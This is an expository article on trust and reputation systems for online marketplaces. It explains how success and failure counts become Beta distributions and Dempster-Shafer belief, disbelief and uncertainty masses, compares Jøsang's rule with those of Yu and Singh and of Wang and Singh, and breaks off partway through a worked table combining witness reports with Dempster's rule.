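# Computing Trust in Agents from Past Successes and Failures with the Beta Distribution and Dempster-Shafer Belief Masses

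## What these systems compute and where they came from

A reputation system collects reports on how members of an online community have behaved and turns them into scores that members can consult before dealing with each other. The members may be people, companies or programs acting for either, and researchers call all of them agents. In a typical case, a buyer needs a spare part and finds three sellers, all strangers. One has completed eight deals properly and failed to complete two properly. Another has a hundred deals on record, eighty good and twenty bad. The third registered this morning and has no record yet.

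One family of systems, developed between 1998 and 2002, assesses each seller from a count of successes, r, and a count of failures, s. With very little arithmetic, the system converts these counts into three shares of belief, one that the seller is trustworthy, one that the seller is untrustworthy, and a remainder that stays undecided. The conversion combines the Beta distribution from Bayesian statistics with the Dempster-Shafer theory of evidence, which has a separate history.

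The original motive was commercial. In *The Beta Reputation System*, Jøsang and Ismail (2002) point out that the law gives little protection in small online deals, since it is often unclear which country's courts have jurisdiction and a lawsuit can easily cost more than the contract was worth. A record of a seller's past deals can partly substitute for the courts. It helps buyers predict what the seller will do, and it gives the seller a reason to behave, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod called the "shadow of the future". The arithmetic below addresses only prediction.

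### Trust, reputation and witnesses

The trustor is the agent that decides whether to rely on another, and the trustee is the agent it would rely on. Trust runs in one direction and has a scope, so someone may trust a mechanic with a car but not with a child. In his 2007 tutorial *Trust and Reputation Systems*, Jøsang distinguishes two meanings of trust. Reliability trust is the trustor's estimate of how probable it is that the trustee will do what the trustor needs, a definition that goes back to the sociologist Diego Gambetta. Decision trust is the willingness to depend on the trustee in a particular situation. Jøsang's example is an old, frayed rope hanging from a third-floor window. A sensible person would refuse to climb down it in a fire drill but would use it in a real fire, because staying inside is then more dangerous, even though their estimate of the rope's reliability hasn't changed.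 The scores in this family of systems measure reliability trust, so a trustor needs a further rule to turn a score into a decision.

Reputation is what a community in general thinks of an agent. It influences trust but doesn't determine it. Jøsang illustrates the difference with two sentences: "I trust you because of your good reputation" and "I trust you despite your bad reputation." The second makes sense because the speaker knows something the community does not, usually from direct experience, meaning the trustor's own past interactions with the trustee.

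A trustor's direct experience of a trustee is better evidence than other agents' reports, but a trustor has no direct experience of a stranger. It then relies on witnesses, which are agents that report their own experience of the trustee. In a centralised system, such as eBay's, a single server collects the reports and publishes a score. In a distributed system, the trustor has to ask the witnesses itself.

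Witnesses should pass on only what they have seen for themselves. Suppose Claire has had ten good deals with a seller and tells Bob, who repeats this to Alice as his own view. If Alice also asks Claire, she counts the same ten deals twice. *An Evidential Model of Distributed Reputation Management* (Yu and Singh, 2002) distinguishes local belief from total belief to avoid this. An agent's local belief comes from its own interactions, and the agent may share this belief on request. Its total belief also includes what witnesses have said, and the agent keeps this belief to itself.

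Counting successes also assumes that everyone means roughly the same thing by success. That assumption is reasonable for a file that turns out to contain a virus, but much less so for a film, where a bad rating may reflect the viewer's taste more than the film's quality. Jøsang assigns such cases to recommender systems, which group people by taste. Another problem is that genuine and fake deals can produce the same count. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings, partly through honest sales and partly by praising each other.

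### From counts to a distribution

Suppose that each interaction with a trustee succeeds with a fixed probability p, which the trustor does not know, and that the outcomes are independent. Before any interaction, the trustor gives p a uniform distribution, treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally plausible.

Now the evidence arrives. If the true rate is p, the probability of any particular sequence of r successes and s failures is p^r (1 − p)^s. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting distribution by this quantity and rescales the result so that the total probability is 1:

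f(p) = [(r + s + 1)! / (r! s!)] · p^r (1 − p)^s

After r successes and s failures, the result is a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible success rates whose shape depends on two parameters, here r + 1 and s + 1. The uniform distribution is the Beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1. Each success adds one to the first parameter and each failure adds one to the second. The order of events doesn't matter, so the system can store only the two totals. Updating in stages also gives the same answer as updating all at once. *On the Trust and Trust Modelling for the Future Fully-Connected Digital World* (Lim, Kang and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, describes how the distribution from one batch of interactions serves as the starting point for the next.

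Most systems report the mean of this curve, the expected success rate:

E = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

With no evidence, E is 1/2. One success raises it to 2/3, a second raises it to 3/4, and a failure after that lowers it to 3/5. The seller with eight successes and two failures gets 9/12, or 0.75, slightly below the raw success share of 0.8. The difference arises because starting from a uniform distribution has the same effect as adding one success and one failure to every record. This pulls E towards 1/2, an effect that is considerable for short records but almost disappears as they grow longer.

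The mean is easy to confuse with the peak of the curve. *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* (Jøsang, 2001) calculates an expected value of 0.8 for a process with seven successes and one failure, and calls this the most likely value of the success rate. But 0.8 is the average over the whole curve, and the most likely value is 7/8, where the curve peaks. This error does not affect the method.

The mean doesn't show how wide the curve is. The standard deviation of p is about 0.29 for the newcomer, 0.12 for the seller with ten deals, and 0.04 for the seller with a hundred. Two sellers can have nearly the same E even when the trustor knows far more about one of them, and the belief masses are meant to show that difference.

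### No evidence, and evidence on both sides

Dempster-Shafer theory starts from a frame, a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true. Here the frame has two members, T for trustworthy and not-T for untrustworthy. Ordinary probability assigns each member a number, and the numbers sum to 1, so a probability of 0.8 for T means a probability of 0.2 for not-T. Dempster-Shafer theory instead assigns belief masses to sets of possibilities. The masses also sum to 1, and the empty set has a mass of 0, but {T, not-T} can have its own mass, which is belief that the trustor has no grounds to assign to T or not-T alone. Yu and Singh give the example of 0.8 on T, 0 on not-T and 0.2 on {T, not-T}, where the trustor has good evidence in the trustee's favour and none against, but is not certain.

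Jøsang calls the three masses belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, and calls the triple (b, d, u) an opinion. Since b + d + u = 1, every opinion is a point in a triangle with belief, disbelief and uncertainty at its corners. Opinions on the bottom edge, where u is zero, are ordinary probabilities.

An example with two urns shows what the third number adds. *An Algebra for Assessing Trust in Certification Chains* (Jøsang, 1999) borrows it from Daniel Ellsberg, who used it to study how people bet. Urn I holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and Urn II holds exactly 50 of each. Anyone forced to name a probability of drawing red would say 0.5 for both, even though the ratio is known only for Urn II. The opinion for Urn I is (0, 0, 1), because there is no evidence, while the opinion for Urn II is (0.5, 0.5, 0), because there is plenty of evidence and it is evenly split. The seller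 who registered this morning resembles Urn I, and a seller with fifty good deals and fifty bad ones is very close to Urn II.

Yu and Singh chose Dempster-Shafer theory over Bayesian methods because, they argue, a Bayesian cannot distinguish a lack of belief from disbelief and has to represent ignorance artificially, with equal probabilities. This criticism is fair if the Bayesian keeps only a single probability, but not if they keep the whole Beta distribution, which is flat for a seller with no history and sharply peaked at 1/2 for a seller with fifty successes and fifty failures. The belief masses are a compact summary of information already in the distribution.

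T makes more sense as a statement about the seller's next deal than as the lasting trait its label suggests. If every seller were one of two types, a seller who consistently delivers half the time would fit neither, and more deals would never push the masses towards one corner. Jøsang's papers avoid this problem by attaching opinions to a statement that will turn out true or false, such as that the agent will cooperate in the next interaction. On that reading, b = d = 0.49 makes sense, because the trustor knows the seller well enough to know that the next deal is equally likely to succeed or fail.

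### The rule

The conversion from counts to masses is short. Belief has the success count on top:

b = r / (r + s + 2)

Disbelief takes the same form, with the failure count in its place:

d = s / (r + s + 2)

The undecided share has a constant on top, so it can only shrink as the record grows:

u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Each success adds one unit of belief and each failure adds one unit of disbelief, while two units always stay undecided. Dividing each count by the total gives the shares of belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u). The seller with eight successes and two failures has twelve units, so b = 8/12, d = 2/12 and u = 2/12. The table compares this seller with the other two and the one with an evenly split record.

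| Trustee | r | s | b | d | u | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten deals | 8 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.750 |
| Newcomer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.500 |
| Hundred deals | 80 | 20 | 0.784 | 0.196 | 0.020 | 0.794 |
| Evenly split | 50 | 50 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.500 |

The expected success rate follows directly from the masses: E = b + u/2, which splits the undecided share evenly between the two sides. For the seller with ten deals that is 0.667 + 0.083 = 0.75, the same figure as the mean of the Beta distribution. (That d and u are equal in this row is a coincidence, because the seller happens to have two failures and the constant in the rule happens to be 2.)

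The sellers with ten and a hundred deals both succeed 80% of the time. Their values of E differ by less than 0.05, but their values of u differ by a factor of more than eight. Disbelief is higher for the longer record, 0.196 against 0.167, although that seller is no worse. This happens because the undecided share shrinks as evidence accumulates, and part of it moves to belief and part to disbelief.

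Uncertainty depends only on n = r + s, the number of interactions. It is 2/3 after one interaction, 1/2 after two, 0.1 after 18 and 0.05 after 38. It never reaches zero, so the opinion for Urn II, which has no uncertainty, is a limit that no finite record reaches. Jøsang calls such opinions dogmatic and doubts that anyone could hold one about a real situation.

The newcomer's row applies equally to an honest beginner and to a cheat who has abandoned a bad record and come back under a new name. This tactic is called whitewashing. A seller with one success and five failures has an E of 0.25, and can double it to 0.5 by opening a new account.

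The 2 and the even split are conventions that a designer can change. The prior weight W, normally 2, is the number of observations that the starting assumption counts for. A larger W makes every score change more slowly as evidence arrives. The base rate a, normally 1/2, is the success rate the trustor assumes before seeing any evidence. With a general base rate, the expected value becomes E = b + a·u, which for W = 2 equals (r + 2a)/(r + s + 2). In a market full of fraud, a designer might set a to 0.1. The newcomer's E then falls from 0.5 to 0.1, while that of the seller with ten deals falls only from 0.75 to 0.683, because a affects only the undecided share. Jøsang's tutorial suggests setting the base rate to the current average of the whole community, so that a newcomer starts with the community's average score.

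### Origins

The theory of evidence is the oldest part of these systems. The statistician Arthur Dempster developed a framework of upper and lower bounds on probabilities in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer extended it in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* in 1976. The theory includes Dempster's rule, a method for combining independent bodies of evidence that later trust systems also borrowed.

Jøsang came to the subject from cryptography. A public key is a published number that anyone can use to check a sender's digital signature, but it is hard to know whose key it is when the only assurance comes from other people's certificates. *A Subjective Metric of Authentication* (1998) reviewed the existing ways of scoring that assurance. Some, like the one in the encryption program PGP, used a few grades such as "marginally trusted", and others used a number between 0 and 1. Jøsang objected that none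 of them could represent ignorance, and proposed opinions as the remedy, along with a way to convert counts of good and bad events into opinions.

That first conversion used a 1 where the later one uses a 2, so b = r/(r + s + 1), and likewise for d and u. Eight positive events and one negative gave the opinion (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The 1999 paper with the urns computed the expected value as (b + u)/(b + d + 2u), which for this opinion is 0.9/1.1, or 0.818, exactly the mean of the Beta distribution for the same counts. The 2001 paper adopted the simpler formula b + a·u, which matches the Beta mean only if the constant is 2. The constant therefore changed along with the definition of expected value, but the underlying estimate did not change. The rule appears in its present form in the 2001 paper, as part of a larger system called subjective logic, which supplies counterparts of AND, OR and NOT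 for opinions.

Jøsang and Ismail applied the idea to commerce in June 2002. Their Beta Reputation System works mainly with the counts themselves, which need not be whole numbers. A buyer who found a deal half satisfactory can report 0.5 of a success and 0.5 of a failure, and the operator can give expensive deals more weight than trivial ones. The system pools reports from different buyers by adding their counts. It can also multiply old counts by a forgetting factor λ, between 0 and 1, each time new evidence arrives, so that recent conduct matters more. The system converts counts into b, d and u only when it needs to discount a report, which means giving it less weight because the witness is not well trusted. Jøsang and Ismail state the rule there and credit it to Jøsang's earlier work.

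Rescaling E to run from −1 to 1 for display gives (r − s)/(r + s + 2), which equals the difference between the masses, b − d. The seller with ten deals scores 0.5 on this scale.

A month later, at a conference in Bologna, Yu and Singh presented a similar model. It also uses the frame {T, not-T}, belief masses and witnesses, and scores reputation as the mass on T minus the mass on not-T, but it derives the masses differently. Each agent keeps its latest ratings of a trustee's service, on a scale from 0 to 1, and sets two thresholds. The fraction of ratings above the upper threshold becomes the mass on T, the fraction below the lower one becomes the mass on not-T, and the fraction between them stays undecided.

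Uncertainty in Jøsang's approach measures how little the trustor has seen, whereas in Yu and Singh's, once there are any ratings, it measures the share that fall between a lower and an upper threshold. With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7, a single rating of 0.9 takes a trustee from complete uncertainty to complete belief in Yu and Singh's model, while Jøsang's rule would give b = 1/3 and leave an uncertainty of 2/3. Jøsang's count-based rule seems more sensible for short records, which are usual among strangers, because it does not treat one good deal as proof. Yu and Singh tested their model in simulated communities of 100 to 500 agents.

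The mapping from counts to masses is Jøsang's. It was in print in 2001, and Jøsang and Ismail used it in a reputation system the following year, but later literature has obscured its origin. The 2021 survey by Lim and colleagues prints the rule with the frame {T, not-T} and describes it as something that two later groups applied to their own reputation systems: Zhang and Cohen (2008), in *Evaluating the trustworthiness of advice about seller agents in e-marketplaces*, and Zhou and colleagues in 2015. The survey cites Jøsang's 2001 paper only for the notions of disbelief and uncertainty, so a reader could easily conclude that the formula dates from 2008. Zhang and Cohen study the reliability of advisers, their word for witnesses. They count how often an adviser's ratings agree with the buyer's own ratings of the same sellers and take the mean of the resulting Beta distribution. They credit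 the Beta Reputation System to Jøsang and Ismail.

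## How the mathematics turns counts into belief masses

The standard rule sets b = r/(r + s + 2), with counterparts for d and u, so eight successes and two failures give a belief of 8/12. Jøsang derived the rule by looking for an opinion whose expected value equals the mean of the Beta distribution. The derivation is clearest with a general base rate a and prior weight W, as Jøsang gave it in the 2013 book draft *Subjective Logic*.

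### From the mean to the masses

The trustor's starting assumption works like W imaginary interactions, of which a share a succeeded. With a = 1/2 and W = 2, that means one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which is the uniform distribution. The real counts add to the imaginary ones, so after r successes and s failures the two parameters of the Beta distribution are

α = r + aW and β = s + (1 − a)W

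The mean of a Beta distribution is α/(α + β). Here the two parameters sum to r + s + W, so the expected success rate is

E = (r + aW) / (r + s + W)

This fraction splits into a part that comes from the record and a part that comes from the starting assumption:

E = r/(r + s + W) + a · W/(r + s + W)

An opinion has an expected value too, b + a·u, because the trustor counts a share a of the undecided mass in the trustee's favour. The two expressions have the same shape, and matching them term by term gives

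b = r/(r + s + W) and u = W/(r + s + W)

Disbelief is the rest of the total of 1, so d = s/(r + s + W). With the standard values of a and W, the seller with eight successes and two failures has a mean of 0.75. Of this, 8/12 comes from the record and 1/12, which is half the uncertainty of 2/12, comes from the starting assumption.

Inverting the rule gives r = W·b/u and s = W·d/u, as long as u is above zero. A witness can therefore send an opinion instead of two counts without losing information, provided both sides use the same W. A trustor who assumed W = 1 would convert this seller's opinion to four successes and one failure.

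### What fixes the rule and what is convention

Equating the means does not by itself require the natural term-by-term match, because there are three unknowns (b, d and u) and only two equations, one for the means and one for the sum of the masses. Jøsang therefore also requires that b rise with r, d rise with s, and u fall as either count grows, a condition he calls "affinity". *MERIT* (2024), which applies opinions to the staging of liver fibrosis, justifies the version for several outcomes in much the same way.

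Other rules also satisfy these conditions. For example, with a = 1/2, a designer could set u = 4/(n + 2)², b = E − u/2 and d = 1 − E − u/2. This rule starts from complete uncertainty, has the right mean and moves in the right direction with every count. Yet it gives b = 1/9 for a trustee with one failure and no successes, so a single failure would lead the trustor to believe in the trustee a little.

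Either of two further conditions excludes such rules. The first is that the masses depend only on the counts and the means agree for every base rate a. Since E is linear in a, with intercept r/(n + W) and slope W/(n + W), b must be the intercept and u the slope. The second is that belief and disbelief are in the same ratio as successes and failures. If b = kr and d = ks, equating the means gives k = 1/(n + W) unless r = an, where continuity gives the same value. Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone (2014) give their own simplified justification in *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty*, which leaves a free constant where the standard rule has 2.

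So reasonable requirements determine the form of the rule, but not the size of W. Jøsang chose W = 2 because it makes the starting distribution uniform when the base rate a is 1/2. This reason doesn't apply to any other base rate. With a = 0.1 and W = 2, the starting distribution has parameters 0.2 and 1.8, and its density rises steeply as the success rate approaches zero.

The choice of W strongly affects opinions based on short records. For eight successes and two failures, W = 1 gives the opinion (0.727, 0.182, 0.091) and an expected success rate of 0.773, while W = 10 gives (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) and 0.65. Market data could guide the choice. If sellers differ little, W should be large so that ten deals hardly move a trustor's estimate away from the market average. In practice, designers tend to keep the default. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*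 (2026), which updates confidence in a system's safety while the system runs, describes W = 2 as the common choice for questions with two answers.

The analyst must also choose the base rate, which is sometimes easy. Jøsang gives the example of a stranger who walks into a clinic. The doctor has no evidence about whether this person has a particular disease, so the opinion is (0, 0, 1). A default base rate of 1/2 would turn that opinion into a 50% probability of infection, which is far too high for a rare disease. Population statistics supply a better figure. For an event that can happen only once, the analyst may have little more than intuition, and Jøsang divides the base rate equally among the possible outcomes when nothing else is known.

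### Graded feedback and more than two outcomes

Real feedback often comes in degrees. Jøsang and Ismail's 2002 system lets a buyer report a value v, from −1 for complete dissatisfaction to 1 for complete satisfaction, and attaches a weight w to the report. It converts them into counts as follows:

r = w(1 + v)/2 and s = w(1 − v)/2

The two counts add up to w. With w = 5, for example, a report of v = 0.6 adds four successes and one failure. *Evidence-Based Trust* (Wang and Singh, 2010) treats Amazon's five-star ratings the same way. One star is a full failure, and each further star moves a quarter of a unit from failure to success, so three stars count as half a success and half a failure.

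The formulas accept fractional counts, but their derivation assumes that each event either succeeds or fails, so it does not cover a half-satisfactory deal. Splitting a report between r and s also loses information. Ten lukewarm reports give r = 5 and s = 5, as do five delighted and five furious ones. In *Dirichlet Reputation Systems* (2007), Jøsang and Haller identify this weakness in the two-outcome model and replace the Beta distribution with the Dirichlet distribution, which extends it to any number of outcomes.

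The system now keeps one count for each rating level. If level i has count r(i) and base rate a(i), and n is the total of the counts, then

b(i) = r(i)/(n + W) and u = W/(n + W)

The expected share of future ratings at that level is b(i) + a(i)·u. With five levels, equal base rates and W = 2, five ratings at the bottom and five at the top give an expected share of 0.45 for each extreme and 0.033 for each level between them. Ten ratings at the middle level give it an expected share of 0.867. Averaging the levels into a single score would hide the difference again, since both records average to half.

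A uniform starting distribution over k outcomes needs W = k. Jøsang and Haller keep W at 2, even though this makes the distribution non-uniform when there are more than two outcomes, because a large W makes the trustor learn too slowly. With a hundred possible outcomes and W = 100, a trustor who saw the same outcome a hundred times in a row would give it only about a 50% chance of happening next. With W = 2, the trustor would give it a 98% chance.

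### Other routes from data to masses

The statistician Peter Walley reached the same numbers in the 1990s without choosing a base rate. His imprecise Beta model starts from every Beta distribution with a given prior weight W, whatever its base rate, and updates them all on the same record. The updated means range from r/(n + W), which is b, as the base rate approaches 0, to (r + W)/(n + W), which is b + u, as it approaches 1. For the seller with ten deals and W = 2, the range is 0.667 to 0.833.

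This gives u a precise meaning independent of Dempster-Shafer theory, as the amount by which the trustor's estimate still depends on the base rate. However, u does not measure the spread of the Beta distribution. For the seller with eighty successes and twenty failures, the range from b to b + u is only 0.784 to 0.804, while the Beta distribution, starting from uniform, puts 95% of its probability on success rates between roughly 0.71 and 0.87. For long records, the range shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the spread of the distribution shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. A trustor who took b and b + u as limits on the seller's true success rate would be badly overconfident. Jøsang rejected that reading and held that belief functions can estimate a probability but cannot set bounds on it.

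Arthur Dempster's own treatment of success-and-failure data, from the 1960s, needs no starting distribution over p. Imagine that each interaction involves a hidden number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and that the interaction succeeds if the number is no larger than p. After r successes and s failures, p must lie above r of the hidden numbers and below the other s. The n hidden numbers cut the line from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps, and the number behind the next interaction is equally likely to fall into any of them. There are r gaps that lie wholly below p, where the next interaction must succeed, and s gaps wholly above it, where the interaction must fail. One gap contains p itself, and there the outcome is open. The masses for the next interaction are therefore

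b = r/(n + 1), d = s/(n + 1) and u = 1/(n + 1)

The general rule gives these masses when W = 1, and so does Jøsang's original 1997 conversion. Dempster's argument thus supports the form of the rule, but with W = 1 instead of the standard W = 2. For eight successes and two failures, it leaves 1/11 undecided, compared with 2/12 under the standard rule.

Yu and Singh depart much further from the standard rule, because their u, which comes from two quality thresholds, does not shrink as evidence grows. Their trustor keeps only the last H responses from a trustee (ten in their simulations), each rated in steps of 0.1, and counts a missing response as 0. If four of the ten ratings are above the upper threshold, three are below the lower one and three are between them, the opinion is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). A thousand responses in the same proportions would give the same opinion.

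The definition as printed counts a response exactly at a threshold towards two masses, which can push the total above 1. This could easily happen with ratings in steps of 0.1, so a programmer has to assign such responses to one side of the threshold.

### Does conflicting evidence add to uncertainty?

Ten successes with no failures and five successes with five failures give the same u under the standard rule, 2/12. Wang and Singh object that a trustor ought to be less certain after the mixed record. They define certainty as the distance between the trustor's distribution f over success rates and the uniform distribution, which stands for knowing nothing:

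c = ½ ∫ |f(x) − 1| dx, with x running from 0 to 1

Since the area under f is 1, the area between the curve and the line at height 1 is the same above the line as below it, and the factor of one half avoids counting this difference twice. Certainty is 0 for the uniform distribution and approaches 1 as the curve concentrates at a single point.

The paper illustrates its definition of certainty with a bin of N balls, each black or white. If someone knows that at least m are white and at least k are black, the share of white balls could lie anywhere between m/N and 1 − k/N. Spreading the probability evenly over that range gives a certainty of (m + k)/N, the fraction of balls whose colour is known.

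For ten successes and no failures, f(x) = 11x¹⁰. This curve is above 1 for success rates over 0.787. That stretch holds 0.928 of the trustor's probability, while the uniform distribution would give it 0.213, and the difference is c = 0.715. For five successes and five failures, f(x) = 2772x⁵(1 − x)⁵, which is above 1 between 0.288 and 0.712. That stretch holds 0.870 of the probability against a uniform 0.425, so c = 0.445. (Wang and Singh print 0.46, a little more than their formula gives.)

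The uncertainty is then u = 1 − c. Belief and disbelief share the certainty c in proportion to the counts, so b = c·r/n and d = c·s/n. For the seller with eight successes and two failures, b is roughly 0.42, d is 0.10 and u is 0.48. The table compares the two versions of u with the standard deviation of the success rate, which measures the width of the Beta distribution.

| Successes and failures | Standard u | Wang and Singh's u | Standard deviation |
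|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0.167 | 0.285 | 0.077 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.167 | 0.478 | 0.120 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.167 | 0.555 | 0.139 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.020 | 0.242 | 0.049 |

Wang and Singh prove that certainty grows with the amount of evidence when the proportion of successes stays fixed. They also prove that, for a fixed amount of evidence, certainty is lowest when successes and failures are equal and rises as the record becomes more one-sided. Finally, they prove that every opinion in their system corresponds to exactly one pair of counts, so agents can convert opinions back into evidence. No closed formula is known for this conversion, and their algorithm finds the total count by repeatedly halving an interval until it reaches the required precision.

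New evidence can also reduce certainty. After a trustee fails ten times, c is 0.715, and ten successes then lower it to about 0.56. The standard u would keep falling over the same ten successes, from 0.167 to 0.091.

Some of their criticism of Jøsang is mistaken. They compare their measure with his older rule, which has a constant of 1 and gives a certainty of 0.80 after four interactions, where the present rule gives 0.667. They also write that Jøsang offered no mathematical justification, although he had published the derivation from the Beta mean nine years earlier. Neither mistake affects the main point, because the present rule also ignores conflict in the evidence.

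The standard deviations in the table partly support them. The curve for a unanimous record really is narrower than the curve for an evenly split record of the same length, and u does not show this. But the opinion as a whole does, because the variance of the Beta distribution follows from E and u:

variance = E(1 − E) · u/(W + u)

A trustor who reads all three masses loses no information, but u alone does not measure all doubt about the trustee.

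However, Wang and Singh's masses do not reproduce the Beta mean. For the seller with ten deals, b + u/2 is about 0.66, while the Beta mean is 0.75. Wang and Singh estimate the probability of a good outcome as b/(b + d), which equals the raw success share, 0.8 for this seller. This estimate is undefined for a newcomer with no record, a case their definition of evidence excludes.

Graded ratings cause another problem. If ten buyers all give three stars, they agree perfectly, but their ratings add up to five successes and five failures, which the formula treats as the greatest possible conflict.

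*Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions* (Jøsang, Cho and Chen, 2018) cites Wang and Singh but keeps u as a measure of missing evidence, called vacuity, and adds a separate measure of conflict, called dissonance. For an opinion on two outcomes with some belief and some disbelief, the dissonance formula reduces to twice the smaller of b and d. It gives 0.833 for five successes and five failures and 0.333 for eight successes and two failures, and it falls to zero as either b or d approaches zero. This seems the better solution, because a trustor who lacks evidence can collect more, while one who already has plenty on both sides would gain little by doing so.

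### Objections to the link with the Beta distribution

In *Can we trust subjective logic for information fusion?* (2014), Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues make a more basic criticism. They object to how Jøsang combines opinions from several sources and to the claim that an opinion is equivalent to a Beta distribution.

On the second point, Dezert and colleagues start from the usual Dempster-Shafer reading, in which b and b + u are lower and upper bounds on an unknown probability. These bounds don't determine how probability is spread between them, so they see no reason to choose a Beta distribution or any other particular curve. The argument is sound when an expert states an opinion directly. When the opinion comes from counts, however, Bayes' rule first gives a Beta distribution, which the masses then summarise. Much then depends on Jøsang's refusal to treat the masses as bounds, which Dezert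 and colleagues call unconventional and disputable.

They also point out that Jøsang's publications contain different conversions, and conclude that at least one must be wrong. The 1997 version is α = 1 + b/u. They date a later version, α = 2a + 2b/u, to 2003, but it was already in the 2001 paper. They quote a third, α = 1 + W·b/u, from a 2013 draft, but the February 2013 draft gives α = aW + W·b/u, which is identical to the 2001 version when W is 2.

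The only real change left is the constant, which went from 1 to 2. It sets how much evidence a given opinion stands for, and neither value is wrong. But two systems that exchanged opinions without agreeing on the constant would misjudge each other's evidence by a factor of two. For example, the opinion (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) stands for eight successes and one failure under the 1997 version, but sixteen successes and two failures under the later one.

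Their remaining objection is that the conversion is not one-to-one. An opinion with a base rate has three free numbers, while a Beta distribution has only two parameters. The distribution with parameters 9 and 3 corresponds to b = 0.667 and d = 0.167 if the base rate is 1/2, but to b = 0.6 and d = 0.233 if the base rate is 0.9. Both opinions have u = 0.167 and an expected value of 0.75, and Dezert and colleagues are right that nobody could tell from the curve alone which one the trustor held. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Approximation of Subjective Logic Operators* (2018) correctly states that W is enough to convert an opinion to a unique distribution, but that converting back requires both W and a fixed base rate. The operator of a reputation system normally sets both, so the objection matters little there.

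Jøsang does not seem to have answered these criticisms directly. His 2018 paper with Cho and Chen repeats that the conversion is one-to-one and writes out W and the base rate, but does not mention the dispute.

However, Jøsang himself had noticed a discrepancy in 2001. Suppose that a trustor knows nothing about two independent statements and wants an opinion on whether both are true. Subjective logic gives (0, 0, 1) with a base rate of 1/4, which corresponds to a Beta distribution with parameters 0.5 and 1.5. Multiplying two independent, uniformly distributed probabilities gives a different density, −ln p. Both distributions have a mean of 1/4, but the first has a standard deviation of 0.25 and the second 0.22. Jøsang listed several possible causes, among them that the conversion "could be imperfect". A simpler explanation is that the product of two quantities with Beta distributions does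 not in general have a Beta distribution, so any system that always returns one must approximate. The problem arises when a trustor applies logical operations to opinions, and it does not affect the conversion of a single record of successes and failures.

### Two readings of T

The standard rule works well when T is a statement about the next interaction, which is how Jøsang's papers use it. For a seller who delivers 80% of the time, belief settles near 0.8 as the record grows.

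If T instead means that the trustee belongs to a trustworthy type, a long record should leave little doubt about its type. Suppose trustworthy sellers deliver 90% of the time and untrustworthy ones 30%, and the trustor starts with even odds. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of T by 0.9/0.3, or 3, and each failure divides them by 0.7/0.1, or 7. Eight successes and two failures bring the odds to about 134 to 1, a probability of 0.993, whereas the standard rule gives a belief of 0.667. Five successes and five failures make the odds about 69 to 1 against T, whereas the standard rule assigns equal belief and disbelief.

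On this reading, evidence can also cancel out. After seven successes and four failures the odds are 0.91 to 1, so the trustor knows hardly more about the seller's type than at the start, even though the standard u has fallen to 0.154. This agrees with Wang and Singh's intuition that conflicting evidence can undo certainty, but it does not support their formula, because the proportion of successes at which the evidence cancels out depends on how the two types behave. In this example, an even split is strong evidence that the seller is untrustworthy.

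In a milder version of the type reading, a seller is trustworthy if its success rate exceeds some level, such as 0.7. The trustor can then get the probability of T directly from the Beta distribution. With a uniform prior, this probability is 0.69 after eight successes and two failures, and over 0.98 after eighty successes and twenty failures. The standard belief for the longer record is 0.784 and would never exceed 0.8 if the seller continued at the same rate.

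Published models do not always distinguish between the readings. Wang and Singh define belief as belief in a good outcome, but they also describe agents as having more or less fixed types, such as an airline whose service depends on its aircraft and staff training. They use "type" to mean a stable success rate, which is compatible with the next-interaction reading. Yu and Singh define T as the trustor's judgement that the trustee is trustworthy, and elsewhere equate trustworthiness with the expectation of cooperative behaviour. If their T refers to the next response, their undecided mass is the chance of a middling response, which is a third outcome rather than a lack of knowledge.

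Jøsang and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about a long-run frequency, such as whether a die is loaded, from uncertainty about a single settled fact, such as who organised the assassination of President Kennedy. Throwing the die often enough removes the first kind. Counts of successes and failures are direct evidence about a frequency. To infer the trustee's type, which is a settled fact, the trustor also has to know how often each type succeeds, and the standard rule does not take that information as an input.

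## How the mathematics combines reports from witnesses

A trustor who relies on witnesses has to merge their reports into one opinion. Suppose two witnesses each report eight successes and two failures in their own dealings with the same seller. Either report alone gives the opinion (0.667, 0.167, 0.167) and an expected success rate of 0.75. Researchers have mainly used two rules to merge such reports, pooling and Dempster's rule, which give very different results.

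### Pooling

Pooling adds up the success counts and the failure counts separately. The two reports become one record of sixteen successes and four failures, which gives b = 16/22 = 0.727, d = 0.182 and u = 0.091. E is 17/22, or 0.773. Both witnesses saw 80% of deals succeed, so the longer record brings E closer to 0.8. It also nearly halves the uncertainty.

Bayes' rule justifies adding the two witnesses' counts of successes and failures if their deals are independent, because updating on one record and then the other gives the same result as updating on all the deals at once.

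Some witnesses send opinions instead of counts. Jøsang's consensus rule pools these directly:

b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)

u = u₁u₂ / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)

The combination rule multiplies each witness's belief by the other's uncertainty, so the better-informed witness has more influence. It treats disbelief the same way. Škorić and colleagues prove that the rule holds for any prior weight W, provided both witnesses use the same one.

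If only one of two witnesses reports an opinion with zero uncertainty, such as (1, 0, 0), the formula returns that opinion whatever the other reports, because zero uncertainty stands for an infinitely long record. If both do, the formula divides zero by zero. Škorić and colleagues exclude such opinions, and a system that takes opinions from strangers would be wise to do the same.

### Dempster's rule

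Dempster's rule multiplies each mass from the first witness by each mass from the second, and assigns the product to the possibilities that both masses allow. T paired with T supports T, and so does T paired with the undecided set. T paired with not-T leaves nothing possible, so that product counts as conflict. For the two witnesses with eight successes and two failures each, the products are as follows.

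| | T (0.667) | not-T (0.167) | Undecided (0.167) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (0.667) | T: 0.444 | conflict: 0.111 | T: 0.111 |
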